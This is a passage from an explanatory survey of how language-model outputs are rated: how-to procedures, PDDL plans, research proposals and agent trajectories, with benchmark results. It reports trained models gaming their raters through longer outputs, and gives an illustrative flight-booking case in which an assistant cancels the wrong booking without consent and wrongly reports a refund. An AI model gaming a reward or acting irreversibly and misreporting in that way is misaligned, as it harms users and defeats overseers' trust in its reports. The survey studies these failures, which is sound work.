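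Five leading language models agreed with the human majority on 76.5% to 83.0% of the 200 procedures, and GPT-5 agreed most often. To get a cheaper rater that other researchers could use, Chang and colleagues trained How2Judge, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts. It agreed with the human majority on 80.5% of the procedures, five fewer than GPT-5, which is too small a gap to mean much. How2Judge's errors matter more for training. It passed about a fifth of the procedures that most annotators had failed, and failed nearly a fifth of those that most had passed.

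### Training on the verdict

Chang and colleagues trained three small models using How2Judge's verdicts as the reward, and all three improved by more than 10 points on How2Bench. The researchers then had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the same outputs to check whether the models had only learned to exploit How2Judge's mistakes. The table gives the percentage of procedures that passed before and after training.

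| Model trained | Rated by How2Judge | Rated by GPT-5 | Rated by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 30.3 → 43.5 | 27.1 → 36.3 | 15.7 → 24.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.5 → 48.6 | 32.6 → 41.4 | 20.1 → 28.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 27.3 → 37.9 | 20.6 → 31.7 | 13.5 → 20.3 |

The improvement appears with every rater. Gemini's ratings are the better check, because How2Judge learned from GPT-5 and may make the same mistakes as GPT-5. The gains were between 6.8 and 9.2 points by Gemini's ratings.

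These gains depended on controlling length. Chang and colleagues found early on that rewriting a procedure in more words could raise its score even when they tried to add no information, so they added a second reward for staying close to the reference's length. In a trial without that reward, Qwen3 8B wrote steps about 1.5 times as long as the reference and scored 67.0%, almost level with GPT-5's 68.0%. Chang and colleagues treat this result as gaming the rater, and such a small model is unlikely to have become as good as GPT-5 at giving instructions. Some of the extra words may still have supplied useful detail, since the criterion counts severe vagueness as a failure.

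### A second test with the same definition

*STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same definition of a critical failure to 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, a site of how-to articles. The human annotators agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.612, and the paper's 8-billion-parameter rater, StepEval, agreed with the human majority on 82.5% of 200 plans. Both figures are close to those of Chang and colleagues, which suggests that trained people and models can apply the definition about as well to a different collection of everyday tasks.

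Given only a goal, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote plans that passed 92.1% of the time on StepBench. This isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 68.0% on How2Bench, which required a fixed number of short steps. StepBench let models choose the length, and longer answers may have had an advantage there too.

Rahmani and colleagues also tested narrower skills on the same procedures. When they shuffled the correct steps, GPT-5.6 Sol restored the original order for 63.0% of procedures, and for 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. The 92.1% score came from a different task, in which the model wrote its own plan and could use any method that worked. The ordering test accepts only the reference order, even when two steps could be swapped without harm, so a low score on it doesn't show that a model's own plans would fail.

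Another task was to write only the next step of a partly finished procedure. A single step is hard to rate by itself, so Rahmani and colleagues replaced the matching reference step with it and rated the whole procedure. Any failure then had to come from the new step, including one that only shows up in context, such as repeating something the user has already done. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 79.7% of the time. An assistant that gives one instruction at a time could be rated similarly if the rater had a good procedure to put the instruction into.

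After Rahmani and colleagues adjusted for topic and length, pass rates for full plans averaged 16.2 points lower on 214 procedures that wikiHow published in 2026 than on older ones. The older articles may have been in the models' training data. The newer procedures may also be harder in ways the adjustment missed, since their goals are stated in fewer words. Either way, GPT-5.6 Sol's plans would probably pass less than 92.1% of the time on unfamiliar tasks.

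### How the verdict differs from a truth rating

Rating whether instructions would fail resembles translating them into the claim "Following these steps will achieve G under conditions C" and judging whether that claim is true. Chang and colleagues state the goal G in writing, so the rater doesn't have to guess what the user wanted. This true-false judgment about the steps gives quite different results from checking whether the text contains false claims.

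The same steps can pass for one goal and fail for another. In StepBench, a small model explained how to blur the background in a Zoom video call. Its steps led to the right menu, then told the user to choose a replacement background. That would work for someone who wanted to hide a messy room, but the steps fail because the goal was to blur the background. Steps can also pass whether or not the beliefs behind the goal are true. One of the procedures that Chang and colleagues published explains how to analyse an astrological birth chart. Steps for doing this can pass even though *TruthfulQA* counts astrological claims as false.

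*TruthfulQA* rates "No comment" as fully truthful, but when instructions are rated by whether they would fail, a refusal is a critical failure because the user can't follow it. Vague wording can also make an instruction useless, even though it makes a claim harder to prove false.

The criterion also allows for more than one good method. If the goal is to decorate a terracotta pot as a gift, a different message on the gift isn't a critical failure. In StepBench, a plan for checking how long a Linux computer had been running passed even though its command differed slightly from the reference, because the command still displayed the answer. Training a model to imitate the reference steps doesn't allow for such differences. When Chang and colleagues trained three models this way that could already follow instructions, all three scored lower, with one falling from 30.2% to 22.1%.

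Raters can differ on how serious a flaw must be to count as critical. After training, Qwen3 4B's procedures passed 43.5% of the time with How2Judge as the rater and 24.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the raters used the same definition, so much of this gap probably comes from how strictly they applied it. A pass rate therefore means little unless the rater is known. Comparisons between models are safer, since the ranking stayed the same when Chang and colleagues rated models from three companies with four different raters.

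### When a passing verdict is wrong

Both teams tell the rater in the prompt that the reference steps are guaranteed to achieve the goal, and that it should rely as little as possible on outside knowledge. If a reference is wrong, a rater that follows the prompt may fail a correct answer for contradicting it. Chang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 whether each reference in How2Bench would reasonably achieve its goal, and it accepted 96.6%, which leaves about 240 of the 7,000 in doubt. GPT-4.1's approval is weak evidence that the rest are correct, because it had extracted, filtered and rewritten the references itself.

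Rahmani and colleagues asked people to check a sample of 200 StepBench references. A majority of the annotators judged 81.5% of them to be correct, meaning that GPT-4.1 had removed the unnecessary steps, kept the necessary ones and put them in a logical order. The figure doesn't apply to How2Bench, which has different procedures, and the annotators were judging the editing more than whether the procedure would work. Still, it suggests that "guaranteed" is too strong.

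One of the prompt's own examples shows how a rater can mistake the reference method for the only method. The goal is to make red lentil dhal, and the reference soaks the lentils for eight hours. The other recipe soaks them for 30 minutes and then simmers them until soft, and the prompt calls this difference critical. Many cooks don't soak red lentils at all, so the shorter soak would probably do no harm. (The recipe also ignores the oven that the goal asks for, which is a fairer reason to fail it.)

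The apartment sale has a similar weakness. Waiting periods and joint ownership rules depend on local law, but neither the goal nor the reference names a country. Claude's "statutory waiting period" may be better advice than the reference's 30 days for readers in places where the period is different.

Counting severe vagueness as a failure is reasonable, but raters have trouble applying this criterion consistently. One How2Bench procedure copies and repairs circular DNA, and its reference specifies temperatures and times for the heating machine. The rater failed Gemini's steps as too vague for calling for a program "optimized for whole plasmid amplification and nick repair", but passed Claude's steps, which called for "appropriate cycling conditions", though neither response gave a temperature. Perhaps an experienced technician could follow both and a beginner could follow neither, but the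 criterion doesn't specify who the instructions are for.

GPT-5 declined to give detailed steps for the same procedure, and the rater counted that as a failure too. This makes sense if the rating only measures whether the user could follow the answer, but using it as a reward would push a model towards answering every request, including those it should refuse. Chang and colleagues say that they will remove procedures involving regulated or high-risk activities before releasing the data, and that the score can't replace expert review where safety matters. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would need a separate rating for safety.

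Nobody carried out the models' steps in either study, so the verdicts are best read as predictions. The agreement figures show that readers tend to reach the same verdict, but they can all overlook the same problem, such as a glue that doesn't stick to the material. Even the references have had little physical testing. Only 59 of the 2,920 wikiHow articles behind StepBench carry a label showing that wikiHow's staff had tried the procedure. Researchers could test the verdicts by having people follow a sample of the steps that passed and a sample of those that failed, then counting how many in each group reached the goal.

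How2Judge also doesn't assess whether a goal is worth pursuing, although Chang and colleagues removed a few nonsensical goals, such as failing an exam, when they built the dataset. It considers other people's interests only if the goal or the reference brings them in. The co-owners' right to buy the apartment counts because the goal mentions the required legal procedure and the reference includes the wait. How2Judge doesn't compare the steps with better alternatives either, so training on its verdicts alone wouldn't teach a model to prefer a quicker method.

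## Rating plans before anyone carries them out

The raters of how-to steps relied on reference steps because nobody has a complete description of how cooking or selling an apartment works. Some kinds of planning do have such a description, and a program can use it to check whether a plan would succeed, so true-false ratings suit these plans well.

### Plans that a program can check

Researchers in automated planning usually describe problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), using two files. The domain file defines the kinds of objects and what each action requires and changes. The problem file lists the particular objects, the starting state and the goal.

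An action's preconditions are the facts that must hold before it can happen. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) gives the textbook definition of a valid plan. Suppose a plan consists of the actions a_0 to a_(n−1), and each action a_i turns the state s_i into the next state, s_(i+1). Then:

the plan is valid if and only if the preconditions of every a_i hold in s_i, and the goal holds in the final state s_n

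A plan that meets the first condition but not the second is executable without being valid.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) uses the example of a package that has to reach London. The plan is to load it onto a truck, drive to London and unload it. If the truck and the package both start in Bristol, a checker can follow the plan like this:

| Step | Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
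|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | Truck in Bristol, package in Bristol |
| 1 | Load the package | Truck and package in the same city | Truck in Bristol, package in truck |
| 2 | Drive to London | Truck in Bristol | Truck in London, package in truck |
| 3 | Unload the package | Package in truck | Truck in London, package in London |

The preconditions hold at every step and the package ends up in London, so the plan is valid. Suppose that driving also requires fuel and the tank starts empty. The truck can still load the package but can't drive, so the three steps are no longer a valid plan. A plan that filled the tank first would be valid. Loading the package and unloading it again in Bristol would be executable but not valid, because the package would still be in Bristol.

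Many researchers run this check with a program called VAL. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) describes how VAL takes the two PDDL files and a plan, tries to execute each action, and compares the final state with the goal. Some checkers, such as the one in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), first test whether the program can read each action. Simulation is enough to check a plan because the plan has a finite number of steps. However, *PDDL2.1* (2011) notes that checkers have to allow a small tolerance for numerical conditions because computers store such numbers with limited precision.

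VAL can also report why a plan fails. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), researchers passed these error reports back to the language model that had written the plan. Each report identifies the step that can't be carried out and the precondition it lacks. For the truck, it would identify step 2 and the lack of fuel.

The check needs no reference plan, so it doesn't reject a good plan for differing from one. *ProtoReasoning* (2025) trained models on planning problems and accepted any plan that passed VAL. Some problems asked for the plan with the lowest total action cost. For these, the researchers also used a planning program to find that minimum and rejected plans that exceeded it. A rating can therefore also account for better alternatives, as long as someone has assigned costs to the actions.

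A plan's validity depends only on the plan and the two files, so anyone who runs the checker will get the same answer. Whether the plan works in the real world also depends on how accurately the files describe that world and how fully they state the goal. If they leave out a closed road, a plan that uses it will pass and the truck will get stuck. If the goal is only that the package is in London, a plan that leaves it on the wrong doorstep there is valid. Someone could also write permission into the files, for example by making the user's agreement a precondition of cancelling booking B, but they would have to think of that in advance, along with everything else that matters.

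### A rubric for research plans

For most research problems, nobody can write a complete description of the world. Carrying out every plan to see what happens is slow and expensive, and in medicine it can be unethical. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) noted that researchers can still criticize a plan before starting work, as an adviser does with a student's proposal. They trained models to write research plans by having another model grade each plan against a rubric.

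Goel and colleagues based their rubrics on published papers. For each paper, Llama-4-Maverick wrote up to three research goals that the work might have started from. For each goal, it also wrote a reference solution and 15 requirements that a good plan would meet. Claude-4-Sonnet cut each list to ten requirements and scored the material for each goal, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring goal from each paper. This produced 6,872 training goals in machine learning, and separate sets from medicine and from recent preprints in eight subjects.

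One goal is to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some of the ten items for grading plans repeat requirements in the goal, such as full automation. Others add requirements, such as a way to decide when to stop revising. One item says the method should use trial and error, as people do when they learn a tool. That looks more like the original paper's solution than something every good plan needs, and a plan with a different method could lose credit.

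The grader looks at the part of the plan that deals with each item and checks it against seven general guidelines. That part of the plan should:

- handle everything the item asks for
- give specific details
- have no overlooked flaws
- justify its choices
- avoid unnecessary cost and effort
- raise no ethical issues
- agree with the rest of the plan

The grader lists every guideline that the plan violates for that item. An item counts as met only if its list is empty, and the score is the share of items met. For example:

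| Rubric items | Violations the grader lists | Items met |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | None | 6 |
| 7 | Not specific | 0 |
| 8 | Not specific, not justified, too costly | 0 |
| 9 | Overlooked flaw | 0 |
| 10 | Contradicts another part of the plan | 0 |

The plan scores 6 out of 10, or 0.6. Item 8 has three violations and item 7 has one, but both count as not met. The scoring is strict about each item, since a single violation fails it, but lenient about the plan as a whole. A plan whose only fault was an unethical experiment could still score 0.9, just as a booking plan could score well without the user's permission.

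Goel and colleagues chose this format because, in early experiments, listing violations grounded scores more firmly in the plan than asking directly for a yes-or-no answer or a number. It also let them see which faults were common and which ones training removed. Small models tended to grade too generously, so the researchers had the grader list the plan's weaknesses before it looked at the items. This made the grader stricter and brought its grades closer to Claude-4-Sonnet's.

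The paper gives no figures for those early experiments. In the closest test, the grader worked without the seven guidelines and marked only whether the plan addressed each item. A small model trained on these marks met 19.8% of items in the full grading, compared with 29.7% for one trained with both the guidelines and the ten specific items, and 20.9% for one trained with the guidelines alone. Both sets of requirements helped, but these results don't isolate the effect of listing violations, because removing the guidelines changed both the criterion and the rating format. The full grading also favours a model trained on it, so Goel and colleagues had three other models compare whole plans. They preferred plans from the model trained with both sets of requirements over plans from the model trained without the guidelines 69.1% of the time.

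As with how-to steps, training without a length rule made the plans much longer, partly because a longer plan has more chances to address each item. Goel and colleagues therefore let the model reason for as long as it liked but limited the plan itself to 750 words:

reward = items met / all items − 1 if the plan breaks the format or length rule

A plan that meets six of ten items but runs to 800 words, over the limit, scores 0.6 − 1, or −0.4. A short plan that meets none of the items scores 0, so the penalty strongly favors plans that stay within the limit.

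### What experts thought of the trained model's plans

Goel and colleagues trained Qwen-3-30B this way on machine-learning goals. They then asked 25 experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare the model's plans from before and after training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes for each comparison, or 225 hours in total.

The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70.0% ± 5.3% of annotations. When all three experts agreed about a goal, the trained model won 31 times and lost twice. The average grade rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, where 8 meant a clear plan with only minor mistakes.

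The overall preference hides a trade-off. The experts also compared the plans on five separate criteria:

| Criterion | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
| Sound investigation | 72.5% |
| Clear what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

Training made the plans more thorough but also more complicated and somewhat less clear. Goel and colleagues suspect that the grader was bad at judging cost and effort. During training, the grader's efficiency scores for the plans rose while Claude-4-Sonnet's fell, a sign that training on plan ratings can exploit the rater.

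The experts rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan. They graded plans leniently, usually marking an item as met if the plan addressed it at all. By their grades, the trained model's plans met 79.8% of the items and the original model's plans met 73.8%.

Model judges were much stricter than the experts. GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet accepted between 22% and 49% of the items that most experts had marked as met, depending on the judge and on which model had written the plan. They rejected at least 89% of the items that most experts had marked as not met. As with how-to steps, the choice of grader affected the scores far more than the training did.

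Goel and colleagues used these three judges to measure improvement in all three fields because they could afford experts only for machine learning. Their abstract reports relative gains of 12% to 22%, while their results section gives a range of 10% to 15%. Averaged over the eight subjects in the preprint set, training on preprints raised the share of items the model met from 27.3% to about 30.5%, which is a relative gain of 12% but only about three more items in every hundred.

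The evidence outside machine learning is also less consistent. When the judges compared whole plans instead of grading items, Claude-4-Sonnet chose the trained model's plans 29.3% of the time for preprints and 28.5% for medicine, while the other two judges chose them more than half the time. The human study is better evidence that the method works, but it covers only one field.

### Whether highly rated plans work

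Nobody carried out the plans in Goel and colleagues' study, so the experts were predicting which would lead to better outcomes. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested how well ratings of research ideas hold up once someone has done the research.

Si and colleagues started with 43 ideas for new ways to prompt language models, which reviewers had scored as written proposals in an earlier study. Human experts had written 19 of them, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The ideas were randomly assigned to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours implementing them and wrote short papers about the results. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing whether a person or a model had come up with the idea. Both rounds of review used scales from 1 to 10.

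| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but their scores fell significantly more, and they ended up lower on all four. The final differences were not significant when each idea counted once, so the study gives stronger evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas than that the human ideas turned out better.

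Ratings help people choose between plans only if higher-rated plans also tend to do better when carried out. Si and colleagues found little sign of this among either AI or human ideas. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas, where 1 would mean that the first scores predicted the second perfectly and 0 that they were no help. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. AI ideas that reviewers rated more exciting before execution tended to be rated less exciting afterwards (−0.32).

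These correlations are very imprecise. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54, so the ratings might have been moderately useful and the study too small to detect it.

Disagreement between reviewers also limits how well any rating can predict results. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored the same 50 research proposals, and their scores correlated at only 0.56. The three best model judges' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. A developer could reasonably use such a model in place of an expert to save money, but this agreement doesn't show that either can tell which proposals would succeed.

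The reviewers' comments help explain why scores fell. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would be solid if the experiments succeeded, but that the method might be ineffective. After execution, almost all of them considered the method's actual performance. They also noticed high computing requirements and missing comparisons with existing methods, which they had rarely mentioned when reading the proposals.

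Changes made during the work explain only a small part of the fall. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the core method. For instance, one AI idea called for a dataset that didn't exist, and six AI ideas proposed human evaluations, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without those six and reached the same conclusions.

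Poor results are a weaker explanation for the fall in novelty scores, because an idea can be new even if it doesn't work. The AI proposals may have made familiar ideas sound more original than they were, and the finished papers may have made this easier to see. If so, part of the gap comes from reviewers having more to read and would have appeared even if the experiments had gone well.

The study covered a narrow kind of research, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. Newer models may write proposals that do better when carried out. Repeating the study would be expensive, so later researchers have mostly looked for cheaper tests.

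### Cheaper tests of the ratings

*HindSight* (2026) compared model judges' ratings of AI-generated ideas with later published research. Ideas rated as more novel were less likely to resemble that research (a correlation of −0.29), while ideas rated as more feasible were more likely to resemble it (0.25). The paper interprets this as a sign that models confuse ideas that sound new with ideas that anticipate later research. But an excellent idea would also fail to match if nobody else thought of it, so the negative correlation for novelty is weak evidence against the judges.

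Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, tested whether models can spot bad experiments. They reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, leaving out the results. Twelve models judged whether each proposal's experiments could properly test its hypothesis. On average, they approved 74.0% of the proposals whose papers the conference reviewers had marked as unsound.

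Ho and colleagues also tried telling the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The models then approved only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but they recognized just 36.2% of the sound ones, down from 91.8%. GPT-5.4, the most accurate model with the ordinary prompt, rejected every proposal with the strict one. A developer using such a judge to choose experiments could therefore get very different answers by rewording the prompt.

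The conference reviewers had read the full papers, so their marks may partly reflect results that the models couldn't see. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 64.8% of those that the researchers called unsound. Both sets of labels are expert opinions, so the benchmark measures whether models agree with experts about a plan's design, not whether the plan produces a good result.

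Developers can avoid some of these problems when a program can carry out the plan. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment and returns its score. They used it on two problems in training language models. After repeatedly proposing, running and revising ideas, a model raised accuracy on a maths task from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a university course with the same assignment reached 68.8%. On the other problem, the best idea cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, compared with a human record of 2.1 minutes.

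Experimental results are a more trustworthy rating of an idea than a forecast, but training a model with experimental scores as the reward improved its average idea and not its best one. The model had settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement.

### Choosing which plan to try

Even automatic experiments can take hours or days, so an AI research agent can usually generate far more plans than it has time to run, and it needs a way to choose among them beforehand. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) found in early trials that language models were unreliable at predicting an experiment's score, so they asked a model which of two candidates was more promising.

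In one system, an agent works on a machine-learning problem for up to 24 hours and repeatedly tries to improve its own program. At each step it writes 15 possible versions. A model compares them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. The model sees the plans, the code and the scores of earlier versions.

Foster and colleagues tested this on 20 problems, using a scale where 1 matches the best published result at the time the benchmark came out. They compared four ways of choosing the version to run:

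| How the agent chose | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Model compares the candidates | 0.711 |
| Model compares the candidates after small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Run every candidate and keep the one with the best validation score | 0.748 |

The last method leaves out the time spent running the rejected candidates, so an agent couldn't really use it, but it gives an idea of how much an agent could gain from better choices. Comparing candidates without running them achieved about 42% of that possible gain (0.027 out of 0.064), and adding pilots raised this to about 70%. Both methods reached the random method's final score in roughly 15 hours.

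This is the most encouraging evidence that people or models can usefully rate plans in advance, but the task was easier than the reviewers' task in the 2025 study. The candidates were versions of an existing program, and the model could see how earlier versions had performed. Like the experts in Goel and colleagues' study, it only had to choose between alternatives for the same goal. The experts' preferences may therefore be more reliable than scores given to unrelated ideas one at a time, though nobody has tested this by carrying out the plans.

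The pilots carry out part of the plan, so the 0.729 doesn't measure how well the model could judge a plan from reading alone. They also used computing time, which slowed the agent's progress at first. They are only possible when someone can try part of a plan without committing to the rest. For example, a user can't cancel part of booking B to find out whether the airline will pay a refund.

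## Rating an agent's actions, step by step and as a whole

Once an agent has acted, the trajectory records what happened, so a rater doesn't have to predict what its steps would do. The rater can judge each step, the run as a whole, or both. Because an action can't be true or false, raters usually ask whether it helped and whether the agent took enough care. They less often ask whether the agent had permission.

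### Labels for single steps

Step labels became well known through work on maths problems. For PRM800K, a 2023 dataset, people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, neutral or negative. Unlike a single mark for the final answer, these labels show where a solution went wrong.

A wrong step in a maths solution does no damage, because the model can go back and try something else. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentProcessBench* that an agent often can't go back, since a tool call may send a mistaken email or delete a file that someone needs. Mistakes in maths come mostly from faulty logic or arithmetic, which the rater can find in the written solution. An agent may misread a website, break a company's rules or believe a customer without checking, so the rater has to know what the agent had seen and which rules applied.

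Fan and colleagues label every message the agent writes, including any tool call in it:

| Label | When a step gets it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | It is factually correct and clearly advances the task | Calling the right tool, ruling out options, noticing and fixing an earlier mistake |
| 0 | It is reasonable but makes little difference | Opening a valid link that returns an error, restating what the agent already knows |
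| −1 | It is wrong or counterproductive | Misreading a tool's output, inventing evidence, breaking a rule, repeating a failed action unchanged |

A statement must be both true and useful to get a +1, so a true statement that adds nothing gets a 0. The neutral label exists because agents often don't know how a website or program behaves until they try it. With only +1 and −1, a rater would have to label a sensible search that found nothing as either a success or a mistake, and training on the "mistake" label would discourage agents from gathering information before they act.

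Fan and colleagues give −1 to a mistake and to every later step that depends on it, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Otherwise, an agent could earn credit for competently carrying out a wrong idea.

Suppose a user has booked an earlier flight (A) and a later one (B) for the same trip, and has asked an assistant to cancel one and get the money back. Only booking A is refundable.

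| Step | What the assistant does | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the user's bookings and finds A and B | +1 | Right tool, correctly read |
| 2 | Opens the fare rules for A, but the page times out | 0 | Reasonable attempt, outside failure |
| 3 | Opens the fare rules for B and takes "non-refundable" for "refundable" | −1 | Misreads the tool's output |
| 4 | Cancels B | −1 | Depends on step 3 |
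| 5 | Tells the user that a refund is on its way | −1 | Depends on step 3 |
| 6 | Checks the refund, finds that none is due, and tells the user what went wrong | +1 | Admits the mistake and stops relying on it |

A strict rater might withhold the +1 from step 6, because an honest explanation doesn't bring the booking back.

Steps 3 and 4 get the same label, although only step 4 was irreversible. The assistant could still have reread the page after step 3, before it spent the user's money. Fan and colleagues give irreversible side effects as a main reason for rating agents step by step, but their labels don't record whether a step can be undone. A developer could have raters mark this separately and hold irreversible steps to a higher standard.

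The labels also reveal little about whether the user consented. If the assistant had read the fare rules correctly and cancelled A, step 4 could have earned +1, even though the user had never agreed to give up the earlier flight. The instructions for model raters give −1 to any step that breaks a policy in the agent's own instructions, so cancelling without consent would get −1 if the airline had written a rule requiring consent, but otherwise might well go unpenalized.

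### How well people and models apply the labels

Fan and colleagues took 200 tasks from four existing tests, which involve answering questions that need several searches, doing wider web research, calling software tools, and providing customer service. Five models attempted each task, producing 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps. Two experts independently labelled each trajectory.

The experts gave the same label to 89.1% of the steps. Some of this agreement would have happened by luck, since two raters who both give +1 to most steps will often match without thinking. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

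κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Fan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.767, which implies that the experts would have agreed on about 53% of the steps by chance alone. Their actual agreement was about 36 percentage points higher, out of a possible 47.

The experts could see the official solutions and the labels suggested by three language models, which may have raised the figure. They didn't just copy the models, since their final labels matched each model's on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, but two people with the same hints may make the same choice in doubtful cases. When a separate group labelled 100 of the trajectories without the models' suggestions, 84.06% of their labels matched the originals. This is probably a better guide to how often careful people agree when they work unaided.

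Models were less reliable. Fan and colleagues tested 20 as raters, and the best was a version of Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before it answers. It matched the experts on 81.6% of steps, but correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of trajectories.

Fan and colleagues examined the errors of two models in detail, and both gave +1 too often. The models had most trouble with neutral steps, which they often marked as positive. Fan and colleagues suggest that the value of an exploratory step may only become clear later, when the agent does or doesn't use what it found. The bias towards positive labels is a problem for training because a rater with this bias rewards some of the steps that the −1 label is meant to discourage.

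Even correct step labels can produce a bad reward if a developer combines them carelessly. The smallest of the five agents completed the fewest tasks but had a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks and so had less time to make mistakes. Rewarding the share of correct steps would encourage agents to give up early, while rewarding the number of correct steps would favour long trajectories.

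Fan and colleagues also tested whether step labels help to pick the best of eight attempts at the same research task. When the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 chose an attempt that it predicted would succeed, the answer was correct 56.6% of the time. Using its step labels to choose among those attempts raised this to 64.2%. When it labelled each step without carrying mistakes forward, the figure fell to 50.9%. The same change lowered Gemini's figure from 58.5% to 52.8%, but raised the figure for the non-reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 49.1% to 52.8%. The percentages fit a test of just 53 tasks, so these three changes would amount to seven, three and two tasks, which is weak evidence for carrying mistakes forward.

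### Grading actions without an expert's example

Training an agent takes ratings of far more actions than experts can label. One shortcut is to compare the agent's action with one that is known to have worked in the same situation. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-CUA*, describe this kind of rule for agents that operate a web browser. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, the score is

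score = same type of action × similar text × click in the right place

Each factor is 1 or 0, so a single mismatch reduces the score to zero. If the reference action was to open the fare rules from a menu, an agent that clicked on an equally good link would score zero. The rule also needs a reference, usually from an expert or a successful run, so it can't rate anything the agent does after reaching a situation that no successful run reached.

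He and colleagues replaced the comparison with a yes-or-no grade from a model. Their agent first works on real websites, which produces a collection of situations, including ones from failed runs. For each situation it then proposes several possible next actions. It doesn't carry these out. The grading model sees the task, the earlier actions and a screenshot that marks where the agent wants to click, and it predicts what would happen. It should fail an action that

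- targets the wrong part of the page
- assumes something that isn't on the screen
- repeats or wastes a step
- doesn't bring the agent closer to the goal

Under its instructions, the model must also fail an action if a strictly better one is available, so the grade depends partly on the alternatives. Training then makes the actions that passed more likely.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed on three sets of web tasks. He and colleagues trained two sizes of the same model. The imitation method copies the agent's own successful runs, and the matching method uses actions from those runs as references.

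| Training method | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, untrained | 27.5 | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| Smaller model, imitation | 29.7 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
| Smaller model, matching | 34.7 | 27.8 | 29.9 |
| Smaller model, graded actions | 42.4 | 34.7 | 28.8 |
| Larger model, untrained | 25.6 | 20.8 | 12.2 |
| Larger model, imitation | 31.8 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| Larger model, matching | 33.8 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
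| Larger model, graded actions | 43.2 | 30.6 | 28.2 |

Graded actions did best in five of the six comparisons. The exception is the smaller model on Online-Mind2Web, where matching was slightly ahead.

Most of the advantage seems to come from having more situations to learn from, rather than from more accurate or flexible judgments about the same ones. When He and colleagues trained the smaller model only on situations from successful runs, matching against a reference gave 34.7% on WebVoyager, and model grades gave 36.6% or 36.8%, depending on the grader. The full method, which also uses unsuccessful runs, where no reference exists, reached 42.4%.

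The grader's strictness made little difference. A small open model passed more than 70% of the actions and GPT-5-mini passed about half, yet agents trained on their grades did about equally well, because training compares each grade with the average for the same situation. If six of eight proposed actions pass, the two failures still score below that average. If a grader passed all eight, the agent would learn nothing about that situation, but the grades wouldn't mislead it either.

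None of the four flaws concerns permission or side effects. A click on "Confirm cancellation" would pass if cancelling was the obvious next step, whether or not the user had agreed to it. The agent couldn't have asked anyway, because its possible actions include clicking, typing, scrolling and giving a final answer, but not asking the user a question partway through.

### Rating how the agent worked and what it achieved

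The rating of a whole run can differ from the ratings of its steps. In Fan and colleagues' data, 64.3% of the steps in failed tool-calling runs were correct, while 14.0% of the steps in successful runs on search questions were wrong. A developer who rates only the result will penalize many correct steps and reward some wrong ones.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore give each trajectory a process rating and an outcome rating. Their rater, the Universal Verifier, uses GPT-5.2 to examine an agent's actions, screenshots and final answer.

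The process rating comes from a rubric that the model writes for each task before it sees what the agent did. In earlier versions, one model call wrote the rubric and scored the run together, and the model tended to choose requirements that the agent had already met. The score is

process score = points earned / points available on the items that apply

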